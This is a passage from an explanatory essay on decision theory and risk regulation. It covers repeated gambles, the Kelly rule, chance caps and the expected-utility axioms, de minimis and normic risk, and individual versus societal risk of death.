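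So the theorem is valid and refutes the colleague's reason, but it does not show that he was irrational. A high probability of coming out ahead cannot justify a sequence of bets by itself, because the size of the improbable loss matters too. Samuelson made the same point about the rule "choose whichever option will more probably leave you better off", which can rank options in a circle. Let X pay $1 with probability 51% and otherwise lose $100. Let Z lose $1 with probability 51% and otherwise pay $100. X probably beats doing nothing, and doing nothing probably beats Z, but Z beats X with probability 74%. A chance cap avoids the circle because it compares each option with a fixed level instead of with the other options.

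Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Their total expected gain is only $50, but the probability of losing money is still 0.04% and the largest possible loss is still $100. Samuelson applied the same reasoning to insurance. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. But if the number of the insurer's owners doubles too, the risk to each owner falls, because each holds a smaller share in more ships. Harm to people often can't be shared out this way. A factory can spread the financial cost of an injury over its shareholders, but the injured person still bears the injury itself.

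### Experiments on repeated gambles

Many people make the same choice as Samuelson's colleague. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight studies in which people were more willing to accept a favourable gamble with possible losses when they would play it many times.

In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), Redelmeier and Tversky offered participants a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. According to Ert and Erev, 45% of the participants would play it once, despite an expected gain of $750. Redelmeier and Tversky found that people sometimes rejected a single gamble but accepted repeated play. But when the researchers singled out one gamble from a larger set, people tended to judge it alone. Physicians likewise made different choices when they considered cases one by one than when they considered the broader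 picture.

People's reluctance to play once depends heavily on wording. When Ert and Erev offered the same odds as a choice between "$0 with certainty" and the gamble, 78% chose the gamble. Refusing one play may therefore reflect a preference for the status quo more than a settled attitude to losing $500.

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler tested whether people understand the effect of repeating a gamble. Many subjects who declined a repeated gamble when it was described in words accepted it when they were shown the probabilities of the possible totals. Benartzi and Thaler also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks if they saw long-term rates of return instead of one-year rates.

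Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, repeated the experiment with 144 people online and added gambles with unfavourable odds. One favourable gamble had 90 plays, each with a 10% chance of paying $0.75 and a 90% chance of costing $0.01. The alternative was a certain $3, about half the gamble's expected gain of about $6. One of the gambles that could only lose money had 50 plays, each with a 90% chance of costing $0.10 and a 10% chance of costing $0.50. The alternative was a certain loss of $4, compared with the gamble's expected loss of $7.

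| Type of gamble | Chose the gamble when described in words | Chose the gamble when shown the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 33.7% | 72.2% |
| Unfavourable, with some gains | 41.9% | 8.3% |
| Losses only | 42.8% | 11.1% |

The last row is the closest to a limit on harm, since harm involves only losses. In that row, seeing the totals made people much *less* willing to gamble. In all three rows, seeing the totals moved people towards the option with the better average, whether or not it was the riskier one. The stakes were small, though, and only the choices about favourable gambles could lead to real payment.

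Knowing that a gamble repeats is not enough to produce the effect. In a second experiment with 291 people, Webb and Shu showed some participants a row of coloured dots for every play but didn't add up the results. These participants took the favourable gambles 53% of the time, compared with 63% for people who read a description and 77.5% for those who saw the totals. The difference between 53% and 63% was not statistically significant.

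One explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and judge each gamble separately. Benartzi and Thaler called this combination "myopic loss aversion" in a 1993 working paper and used it to explain why investors demand such high returns on stocks. In the colleague's case, the kink in his utility function moves to his new wealth after every toss, so he refuses each bet in turn even though he would accept the package.

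The effect is less general than this explanation suggests. Moher and Koehler had students invest in gambles with a positive expected return, either one at a time or in sets of three. Students invested more in the sets when all the gambles were identical, but not when the odds varied slightly between them, and few real risks are identical from one trial to the next.

People also seem to judge a repeated gamble mainly by its probability of a loss. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business students assessed gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. They correctly saw that the spread of the total grows with the number of plays, but their risk ratings followed the probability of losing money and had little to do with the spread. These results are better evidence for why the colleague has this intuition than for whether it is correct.

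### When losses compound

So far we have assumed that the results of trials add up, but sometimes they multiply. Suppose a coin toss multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, and the person bets all of it every round. The expected factor is ½(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05, a gain of 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, or about √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round, so a typical player loses about 5% per round.

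With a starting stake of $1,000, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $131,500, while the median is about $5. The player has a 14% chance of finishing ahead, which requires at least 56 wins. The average is high because a few outcomes produce enormous fortunes.

A cap on expected loss would permit every round of this game, since each round has an expected gain. The same could happen with a fish stock. If it grows by 50% in good years and shrinks by 40% in equally likely bad years, its expected size rises every year, but the stock will almost certainly dwindle away.

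The law of large numbers still holds here, but for logarithms. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the average log growth per round settles at ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053. The *Kelly rule*, named after the engineer John Kelly, is to stake the share of one's wealth that makes this long-run growth rate as high as possible. For an even-money bet with a winning probability of p above one half, Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, gives that share as 2p − 1. To derive it, write f for the share and maximise

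p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The gambler with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of their wealth each time, instead of all of it. In the game with factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the best share is 25%, which gives a typical gain of 0.6% per round, whereas staking everything gives a typical loss of 5%. Typical growth is zero if the gambler stakes 50% and negative if they stake more.

The physicist Ole Peters has drawn a broader conclusion from such examples. He calls a process *ergodic* if its average over time in one long run equals the expected value. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that economists rely on expected values even where the two differ, and that many puzzles about human choice disappear once economists account for the difference. On his account, a person lives through one sequence of events and should care about how fast their wealth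 grows over it. When each outcome multiplies wealth by some factor, this gives the Kelly rule without any assumption about psychology.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticised this position in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Long before Peters's paper, economists had argued over the same underlying question of whether the Kelly rule is right for everyone. Choosing the highest growth rate is equivalent to maximising expected log utility, and Ross (1999) objected that advocates of the growth rate in effect declare all other utility functions irrational.

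Samuelson (1971), in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that the growth-maximising strategy is virtually certain to end up ahead over a long enough sequence. He denied that this makes it the best strategy, for the same reason he had given his colleague: an unlikely outcome can still add a great deal to expected utility. In the game above, someone whose utility is the square root of wealth does best to stake 50% every time, however many rounds there are. Typical growth is then zero, but the rare fortunes make up for it. In the *Samuelson Interview* (2018), Samuelson recalled that economists used to think risk diminishes over a long horizon. He said that for investors with utility functions of this family and independent returns, the right choice is the same with one year to go as with 100,000.

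The two sides can agree about small stakes. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues for taking Peters's bet with a $100 stake, provided it is not one's last $100. The Kelly rule also recommends taking the bet to a person with $10,000, for whom the stake is 1% of their wealth. The two sides disagree about what to do when the stakes are a large share of what one has. Peters is right that the expected value can then be a very poor guide to what will happen, but this does not make the growth rate the right goal for everybody. A person who dreads ruin more than log utility implies should stake less than the Kelly rule recommends.

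### Can a cautious person stay cautious over a lifetime?

Expected utility theory explains caution by the shape of the utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* adds a second source of caution by letting people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Both theories start with the utility of the worst outcome and add a weighted gain in utility for each step up to a better outcome. Expected utility theory multiplies each gain by p, the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory multiplies it by r(p), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of its value instead of half.

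Suppose someone has this attitude and values money linearly. Samuelson's $200 bet is then worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25 to them, so they refuse it. Two bets are worth −12.5, and three are worth about 9.4. A hundred are worth about 4,150, which is 83% of their expected value of 5,000, and 10,000 bets are worth 98% of theirs. This person refuses a single bet at every wealth level but accepts a sequence of three. This does not contradict Samuelson's theorem, which applies only to people who maximise expected utility.

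In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) uses this convergence to object to Buchak's theory. People face many risky choices over a lifetime. Thoma argues that, on common assumptions about rational choice over time, they should be guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action rather than to each gamble alone. Buchak's theory then recommends approximately what expected utility theory does, so it is no real alternative. Buchak could reply that people may judge gambles one at a time. But then the same person would refuse three bets in succession and accept them as a package, so the theory could no longer be said to describe a steady disposition towards risk. Thoma sees this as a challenge to alternatives to expected utility theory in general.

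In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson (2021) defends such theories against long-run arguments. The example above suggests one reason to doubt that the long run removes all caution. The convergence depends on many independent gambles of similar size, and it fails if one gamble dwarfs the rest. Suppose the person who has accepted a hundred of Samuelson's bets can add one with stakes a thousand times higher, an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000. Adding it lowers the value of the whole package from about 4,150 to about −20,400, so they should refuse it almost as firmly as if they had never made the small bets. A rare disaster can likewise dwarf ordinary harm. One accident under Option D does as much harm as 12,500 years of Option A.

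## Are threshold rules consistent with expected utility theory?

A chance cap has two thresholds, the harm level c and the permitted probability δ. The first is compatible with expected utility theory, because someone who cares only whether harm exceeds c can assign a disutility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, then weigh the average against the benefits. The second conflicts with the theory's axioms. Under a cap of 1%, an operator may accept a 0.9% chance of an accident for a trivial gain but must refuse a 1.1% chance however large the gain. One practical result of this conflict is that a free safety test can leave an operator worse off.

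### Why utility goes inside the average

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms in 1944. They concern preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
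- *Transitivity*: if L₁ is at least as good as L₂, and L₂ is at least as good as L₃, then L₁ is at least as good as L₃.
- *Continuity*: if L₂ ranks between L₁ and L₃, some gamble between L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the person ranks lotteries by E[u(X)] for some utility function u. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

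A sketch of the proof shows why u goes inside the average. Suppose there is a best possible outcome and a worst one. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between these two. Let u(x) be the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, swapping each outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. After all the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall probability of the best one is

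p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities in the original lottery. A higher probability of the best outcome is better, so this sum ranks the lotteries, and the sum is E[u(X)]. The axioms therefore lead to the ESR order, judging each outcome and then averaging. They say nothing about the shape of u, which may be curved or have a step at c.

### A coin toss that beats both of its prizes

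SER with several objectives can violate independence, as the shoe workshop shows. Outputs of (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good for the workshop, because neither contains a pair. Independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with (0, 10). But the first mixture is a coin toss between left shoes and right shoes, which SER values at 5 pairs, while the second is still (0, 10) for certain, which SER values at zero.

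A workshop that stores its shoes does gain from the coin toss, but one day's output is then only part of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists now take an outcome to include everything about the situation that matters to the person deciding. If a trial lasts a hundred days and the workshop pairs its stock at the end, ESR values a daily coin toss at about 460 pairs, or 4.6 a day. SER's figure of 5 a day approximates this, and the approximation improves over longer periods. SER does not conflict with the axioms when it is used as an approximation in this way.

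Fairness gives another reason to prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. If two patients need the same kidney, drawing lots may seem better than giving it to either one directly, even if the kidney matters equally to both. A defender of the axioms can reply that winning a kidney in a fair draw and receiving it as a favour are different outcomes. That is reasonable here, but if people may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference violates an axiom, the axioms rule out very few preferences.

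### How a hard limit on an average violates the axioms

Suppose an operator maximises average benefit subject to a 1% cap on the probability of an accident, and ranks every plan that passes the cap above every plan that fails. This ranking violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Take three prospects: a benefit of 100 with no accident, a benefit of 50 with no accident, and an accident with no benefit. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and the third to be exactly as good as the second. But a gamble with an accident probability of at most 1% passes the cap and has an average benefit of at least 99, so it ranks above the certain 50. Any gamble with a higher accident probability fails the cap and ranks below the certain 50.

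The cap also violates independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third prospect, at the same odds, leave their order unchanged. Suppose plan R has a benefit of 100 and a 1.5% risk of an accident, and plan S has a benefit of 50 and no risk. R exceeds the cap, so the operator has to choose S. Now suppose the chosen plan goes ahead only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing happens. R's risk falls to 0.75%, which is within the cap, and the operator now prefers R because its average benefit is 50 and S's is 25.

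A cap on expected harm has the same defect. If an accident does 1,000 units of harm, a cap of 10 rules out the same plans in both examples. The conflict therefore comes from putting a hard limit on an average, whether of harm or of an indicator.

A sure cap violates continuity but need not violate independence. An operator can rank plans from lowest to highest probability of exceeding c and use benefit only to break ties. Mixing each of two plans with a third in the same proportion then leaves their order unchanged. However, under this ranking even the smallest difference in that probability outweighs any difference in benefit.

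### A free test that lowers the expected benefit

If a rule violates independence, learning more before deciding can leave an operator worse off. Suppose an activity is worth 100 and has a 0.8% probability of carrying a hazard that will cause an accident. Under a 1% cap on the probability of an accident, the operator may go ahead without testing. If the operator instead uses a free, perfectly accurate test and the cap applies again after the result, it must stop in the 0.8% of cases in which the test finds the hazard, and the expected benefit falls from 100 to 99.2.

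| Free test | Probability of having to stop | Expected benefit | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | |
| Finds half of all hazards, no false alarms | 0.4% | 99.6 | −0.4 |
| Finds every hazard, no false alarms | 0.8% | 99.2 | −0.8 |
| Finds every hazard, false alarms in 10% of safe cases | 10.7% | 89.3 | −10.7 |

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower value. The first two tests in the table reproduce that ordering. An imperfect test can also be worse than a perfect one, as the last test shows. After its alarm, the probability of a hazard is only about 7.5%, but this is enough to stop the activity.

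Someone who maximises expected utility can never lose by looking at free information, because they can still act as they would have done without it. The capped operator can't always do this. Before the test, the plan to test and then go ahead whatever the result has a risk of 0.8%, which is within the cap. After a bad result, going ahead is certain to cause an accident, so the cap forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general proof by Hammond that people who do not maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, meaning that they do not choose by consequences alone.

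A regulator could remove the penalty on information by applying the cap only once, to the whole plan before the test. The operator would then lose nothing by testing, but could run the facility even if the test showed that an accident was coming, which few regulators would want. Applying the cap after the result is safer, even though it discourages the operator from testing.

The natural reply to Blau's puzzle is that the calculation leaves out the accidents that the test prevents. Suppose an accident does harm H, measured in the same unit as the benefit. Going ahead without the test is worth 100 − 0.008H. Testing and stopping if there is a hazard is worth 99.2, which is better whenever H exceeds 100. If H is 10,000, the untested activity is worth 20 and the test adds 79.2. If H is below 100, it is better to continue despite the hazard, so the test neither adds nor removes value.

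Researchers argued for years over whether this kind of reply successfully defends chance-constrained programming, the planning method built on chance caps. Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, disputed Blau's conclusions in a 1975 reply. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance-constrained programming with a method that puts a cost on correcting bad outcomes afterwards, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper responded in 1983, arguing that the example Hogan and his co-authors used was in error.

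Jagannathan then added a utility function to a chance-constrained problem and found that information behaved normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this produces a different problem and therefore does not refute examples like Blau's. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within the chance-constrained framework.

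LaValle's objection is correct, because a cap can lead to choices that no single charge per accident would reproduce. Under a 1% cap, an operator takes a benefit of 100 with a 0.9% risk over a safe benefit of 50. A charge leads to the same choice only if it is below about 5,600. The cap also makes the operator choose the safe 50 over a benefit of a million with a 1.1% risk, which a charge would do only if it exceeded 90 million. Counting the avoided harm explains why a test is worth having, but it replaces the cap with expected utility. An operator told to maximise profit within the cap still has a reason not to run the test.

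### Two permitted risks that add up to a forbidden one

Moral philosophers faced the same difficulty when they asked how absolute prohibitions apply under uncertainty. A prohibition is absolute if no amount of good can justify breaking it. Absolute prohibitions are an example of *lexical priority*, in which one kind of reason outranks any amount of another. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, Huemer gives the example of a right not to be killed that holds even if killing one person would save the rest of the world.

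A prohibition on a kind of act, such as killing, needs a way to handle acts that only might be of that kind. If any probability of killing someone were enough, the prohibition would forbid almost everything, including driving to work, and if certainty were required, it would almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid an act when the probability is above some threshold between these extremes, which is a chance cap.

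A threshold leads to the splitting problem, where two acts are each permissible but performing both is not. For example, two independent acts that each have a 0.6% risk of killing someone both pass a 1% cap, but performing both has a risk of 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, which exceeds the cap.

This is not yet a paradox, since a person with $10 may buy either of two $6 books but not both. The problem becomes harder when each act is a duty. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche, perhaps on purpose, that will kill ten people unless the skier is shot. Suppose the prohibition covers only killing the innocent, and the probability that the skier is innocent is just low enough to permit shooting. Then saving the ten may be a duty. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people.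 Shooting each may be a duty, but if both are shot, the probability of killing at least one innocent person exceeds the threshold. Someone who fulfilled both duties would then be doing something forbidden.

Some defenders of absolute prohibitions answer that the prohibitions protect individuals. If two acts endanger different people, nobody faces a risk above 0.6%. The 1.2% is the probability that somebody dies, and no individual can complain about it on their own behalf. This is convincing as an account of rights, but a regulator still has reason to worry about total deaths, since exposing 10,000 people to a 0.6% risk of death each would kill 60 of them on average. The answer also doesn't cover cases where both acts endanger the same person, who can still complain about the total risk.

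Another possible solution is to apply the threshold to a whole course of action. But if the course is a lifetime, every drive to work uses up some of the allowed risk. If the course includes only future acts, people can carry out a forbidden plan one step at a time, because once the first act has turned out to be harmless, its risk no longer counts and the second act is permitted.

Splitting an activity can also bring it under an expected-harm cap. Two facilities that each have an expected harm of 6 pass a cap of 10, although their combined expected harm is 12. A regulator can address this by defining what counts as one facility and one trial, and by adding up risks from the same operator. Any such boundary is partly a convention, which is acceptable in a licence but awkward for a moral theory whose judgments of what is right are not supposed to depend on how acts are grouped.

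Lazar and Lee-Stronach avoid a probability threshold by putting a ceiling on the total disutility of the lesser harms. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates their idea with headaches. Suppose the first headache has a disutility of 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if a death has a disutility of 2 or more, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. All four axioms hold, because every disutility is an ordinary finite number.

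This approach produces something like a cap. If a death counts for 2 million, no number of prevented headaches can justify a risk of death above 1 in a million. The drawback, as Smith points out, is that equally painful headaches count differently. On these figures, the tenth person's headache counts 1/512 as much as the first person's.

### Ignoring negligible risks

Another approach gives each outcome two numbers, one for deaths and one for headaches, and compares the second numbers only if the first are tied. In Smith's example, a death has the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). This *lexicographic* utility, named after the way a dictionary orders words, violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms.

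Lexicographic utility works better than assigning infinite disutility to a death. For example, a doctor might have to choose between three cures that cause fatal reactions in 20%, 1% and one in 100 million cases. If a death is infinitely bad, all three cures have the same infinite expected disutility, so the doctor may choose any of them. Lexicographic utility ranks the safest cure first.

But *any* difference in the probability of death now decides the matter. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian, so on this view the driver should stay at home and let the friend suffer. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring risks below a threshold. Such risks are usually called *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

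De minimis thresholds also protect against extravagant claims. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024), Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. Even if the threat has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, several billion possible deaths give an expected loss of several lives, so expected utility theory seems to recommend handing over the wallet. Assigning the threat a lower probability doesn't avoid this, because the stranger can always make the threat worse. A person who ignores risks with a probability below one in a million can keep the wallet.

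Almost any risk can be divided into parts small enough for a threshold rule to ignore. Smith gives the example of drilling into a wall that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. If the threshold is 1 in 15,000, the risk of asbestos counts. But the risks of blue asbestos and of brown asbestos are each 1 in 20,000, so a person who lists them separately may ignore both. If outcomes are described in enough detail, all of them can fall below the threshold. In a random draw from 10 million pills, each pill has a 1 in 10 million chance of being drawn. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, every possible result is negligible, which leaves no outcomes from which to calculate expected utility.

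Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise objects that decisions depend on how someone describes the world. He adds that a person who ignores a possibility becomes indifferent to changes in its probability below the threshold. Such a person would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a two-in-a-million risk if both were below the threshold.

A chance cap avoids the asbestos version of the problem. It limits the probability of the single event X > c, and calculating that probability means adding up every way the harm could exceed c, including through blue or brown asbestos. An operator therefore gains nothing by splitting up outcomes, but still gains by splitting up activities.

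### Abnormality in place of probability

Smith blames the asbestos problem on using probability to decide which risks are negligible. He proposes using *normic* risk instead, which depends on how abnormal an outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal accident on a short, familiar drive would need one, such as a brake failure or the driver losing consciousness. Drawing the one marked ticket from a barrel of a million would not, because some ticket has to come out and each is as normal as any other.

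Each possibility has a degree of abnormality of 0, 1, 2 and so on, where 0 is fully normal. The degree for "X or Y" is the lower of the degrees for X and for Y, since an explanation of either one also explains why "X or Y" is true. A decision-maker may ignore outcomes above some degree and then maximise expected utility over the rest, using ordinary probabilities.

Splitting an outcome into narrower ones no longer keeps the risk from counting, because if "blue or brown asbestos" is normal enough to count, so is at least one of the two colours. The same rule solves the problem of the two acts. If an accident from each act would be too abnormal to count, so would an accident from at least one of them, so the pair is permissible whenever each act is permissible on its own.

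Normic risk can also differ between choices that carry the same probability of harm. Defenders of continuity often say that people who would never accept a gamble between $10 and death will still cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Smith argues that the two choices are not equivalent, because being hit by a car while crossing would need a special explanation and losing the gamble would not.

However, the feature that solves the splitting problem also makes it easy to miss real dangers. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and collapses if any one fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so its failure would be abnormal, and by the rule for "or" the collapse of the roof is just as abnormal. Yet if each support independently has a 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open. It is serious for anyone writing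 a limit on industrial harm, because large accidents often happen in systems with many individually reliable parts.

Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three other objections, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that his theory can permit an act that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. If two acts have the same results in every normal situation, but the second is worse in an abnormal one, someone who ignores the abnormal situation may choose either. Smith suggests using full expected utility to break ties. This resolves exact ties, but if the second act were better by one cent in the normal situations, the theory would still permit it, however bad its result in the abnormal one.

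Their second objection concerns dangers that people could reduce with little effort or expense. Early Lyme disease can be treated effectively but may cause no symptoms. Smith replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence, and that a person with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a holiday. This seems right about the holiday, but it is less convincing about whether to take a very easy precaution, since the objection rests on how little the precaution requires.

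The third objection is that the theory lets people ignore very severe risks, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith answers that low average levels do not make a high level abnormal, although a thorough test with a clean result would make it abnormal. But he accepts that some extreme possibilities are negligible. Otherwise, a person's choice of grocery store could depend on the remote chance of hitting a diplomat's car and starting a nuclear war.

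### The remaining case for a hard limit

None of this rules out hard limits, because people can reject an axiom or adopt a rule for practical reasons without accepting it as a complete account of what matters. Rights are the usual reason for rejecting continuity. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that society must not infringe a person's rights for the sake of general benefits, and someone who agrees will deny that a large enough gain to others can always compensate for a death. But nobody thinks a right to life forbids all driving, so the right must allow some risk. It supports a cap on the total risk that others impose on each person. It gives much less support to a cap on the probability that anyone is harmed, and it does not determine whether the figure should be 1% or 0.1%.

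Irreversible harm is a weaker reason for a threshold rule than it first appears, because expected utility theory can account for irreversibility without a threshold, through a very high disutility and the value of waiting for more information. A stronger approach is to give avoiding irreversible harm lexical priority. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* does this for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. But unless some risks are negligible, even a one-in-a-billion difference in the probability of catastrophe then overrides every ordinary consideration. This supports something close to a cap on harm that holds with certainty, not a rule that tolerates a fixed 1% risk.

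Distrust of trade-offs is a stronger reason for a threshold rule, and it is compatible with all four axioms. An operator who may exceed a limit whenever the benefits are large enough has a reason to exaggerate them, much like the stranger with the nuclear threat. Suppose an activity has a 2% chance of an accident that causes harm of 10,000, so its expected harm is 200. Every applicant claims a benefit of 1,000, but some would really produce only 100. If the regulator can't tell them apart, approving an honest applicant gains 800 on average and approving a dishonest one loses 100. Refusing everyone is the better policy only if dishonest applicants outnumber honest ones by more than eight to one. A regulator who maximises expected utility may therefore adopt a hard cap if false claims are common and harmful enough.

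Enforceability supports a cap in a similar way. An inspector can apply a cap without knowing how much the operator earns, and an operator can learn in advance which plans would exceed it. A charge for each accident would let the operator, who knows the benefits best, weigh them against the harm, but it only works if the operator can pay. Suppose a company with assets of 1,000 risks a 2% chance of an accident costing 10,000. Its expected charge is at most 20, so it will go ahead for a benefit of 100 even though the expected harm is 200. A cap that applies before the accident does not depend on the company's assets.

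A regulator who adopts a cap for these practical reasons does not have to ignore risk below the cap. Charging operators for the harm they do, up to the amount they can pay, gives them a reason to reduce a 0.9% risk and to want the results of a free test. If the charge is too small to do this, the regulator can require the test.

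## Should one accident with a hundred deaths count like a hundred accidents with one?

The caps discussed so far limit one number, such as units of damage. When the harm is death, a regulator may also care who bears the risk and whether the deaths happen together. Three lotteries over two people, Ann and Bob, show how these two concerns differ.

| Lottery | Ann's risk of death | Bob's risk of death | Expected deaths | Most deaths possible |
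|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss picks who dies | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides whether both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

These lotteries have the same expected number of deaths, so a cap on expected deaths allows either all of them or none. A cap of 0.6 on each person's risk excludes only the lottery in which Ann dies for certain, and a cap of one death per event excludes only the one in which both people may die.

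Safety regulators use *individual risk* to mean the probability that a particular person dies, usually per year. *Societal risk* is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Expected deaths are the sum of everyone's individual risks, so they depend on how many people face the risk but not on whether those people would die together.

### People's prospects and final outcomes

An *ex ante* evaluation takes each person's prospects before the coin lands and then assesses how fairly they are distributed. An *ex post* evaluation scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. If each person's well-being is a separate objective, ex ante evaluation follows the SER order and ex post evaluation the ESR order.

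The economist Peter Diamond argued for the ex ante view in 1967 with a case like the kidney draw in the previous section. He preferred tossing a coin between Ann and Bob for a prize to giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a chance. Fleurbaey points out in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) that the two options are equal in an ex post evaluation, since one person gets the prize and the other gets nothing either way.

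Fleurbaey objects that something certain to turn out badly can count as acceptable on the ex ante view. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and hurt those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, well-being will be distributed much more unequally than without the change. But if everyone's expected well-being stays the same, the change counts as harmless on the ex ante view.

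The usual ex post method has a different defect. To favour equality, it applies a concave function such as the square root to each person's well-being, adds up the results in each outcome, and then averages over outcomes. This penalises risk even when everyone shares the same fate. If Ann and Bob are each indifferent between 2 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0, the method still prefers giving them both 2 for certain to a gamble in which they both get 4 or both get 0.

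Fleurbaey's solution is the *expected equally distributed equivalent*. For each outcome, the evaluator finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it, and then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. With square roots and two people, the level for one outcome is

((√u₁ + √u₂)/2)²

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's well-being. If survival is worth 4 and death 0, an outcome with one survivor has a level of 1, although average well-being is 2. The difference is the penalty for inequality. If both survive the level is 4, and if both die it is 0.

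| Method (higher is better within a row) | Ann dies | Coin picks who dies | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected well-being | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ex ante, square roots of expected well-being | 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Ex post, average sum of square roots | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Fleurbaey's method ranks the both-or-neither lottery first because that lottery never leaves one person dead and the other alive. A cap of one death per event excludes only that lottery. None of the four methods supports such a cap, since none ranks the both-or-neither lottery below the other two.

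Many people would still rather avoid a disaster that kills everyone. Fleurbaey suggests that this is because they worry about what happens afterwards, such as the loss of future generations. His framework already includes everyone with a stake in the outcome, so he would count those losses directly. Someone who thinks the death of a whole village is worse than the same number of scattered deaths therefore has to identify the further harm, such as orphaned children or a lost way of life.

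His method has an awkward feature of its own. Suppose Bob has a well-being of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent and the choice doesn't affect Bob, but the gamble lowers the method's score from 2 to about 1.71 because it makes the two unequal. Even the well-being of people who died long ago could affect the evaluation of a new risk, so a safety regulator could hardly apply the method to a chemical plant.

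Fairness and avoiding large accidents can also conflict directly. Fleurbaey credits Ralph Keeney (1980) with the point that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some individuals, which goes against equity. The conflict is easiest to see when deaths are independent. If person i has a risk of pᵢ, the variance of the number of deaths is

Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ²

With expected deaths Σpᵢ held fixed, equal risks minimize Σpᵢ² and so maximize the variance. If one person out of a hundred is certain to die and the others are safe, there is exactly one death. If all hundred have an independent 1% risk, expected deaths are still 1, but there is a 26% chance of two or more. The coin toss that picks one victim avoids the conflict only because Bob's death guarantees Ann's survival, and real hazards rarely link deaths in this way.

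### Limits on each person's risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most workplace risks in Great Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. An individual risk of death is generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and above 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million a year, it is broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits the risk is tolerable, but operators have to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

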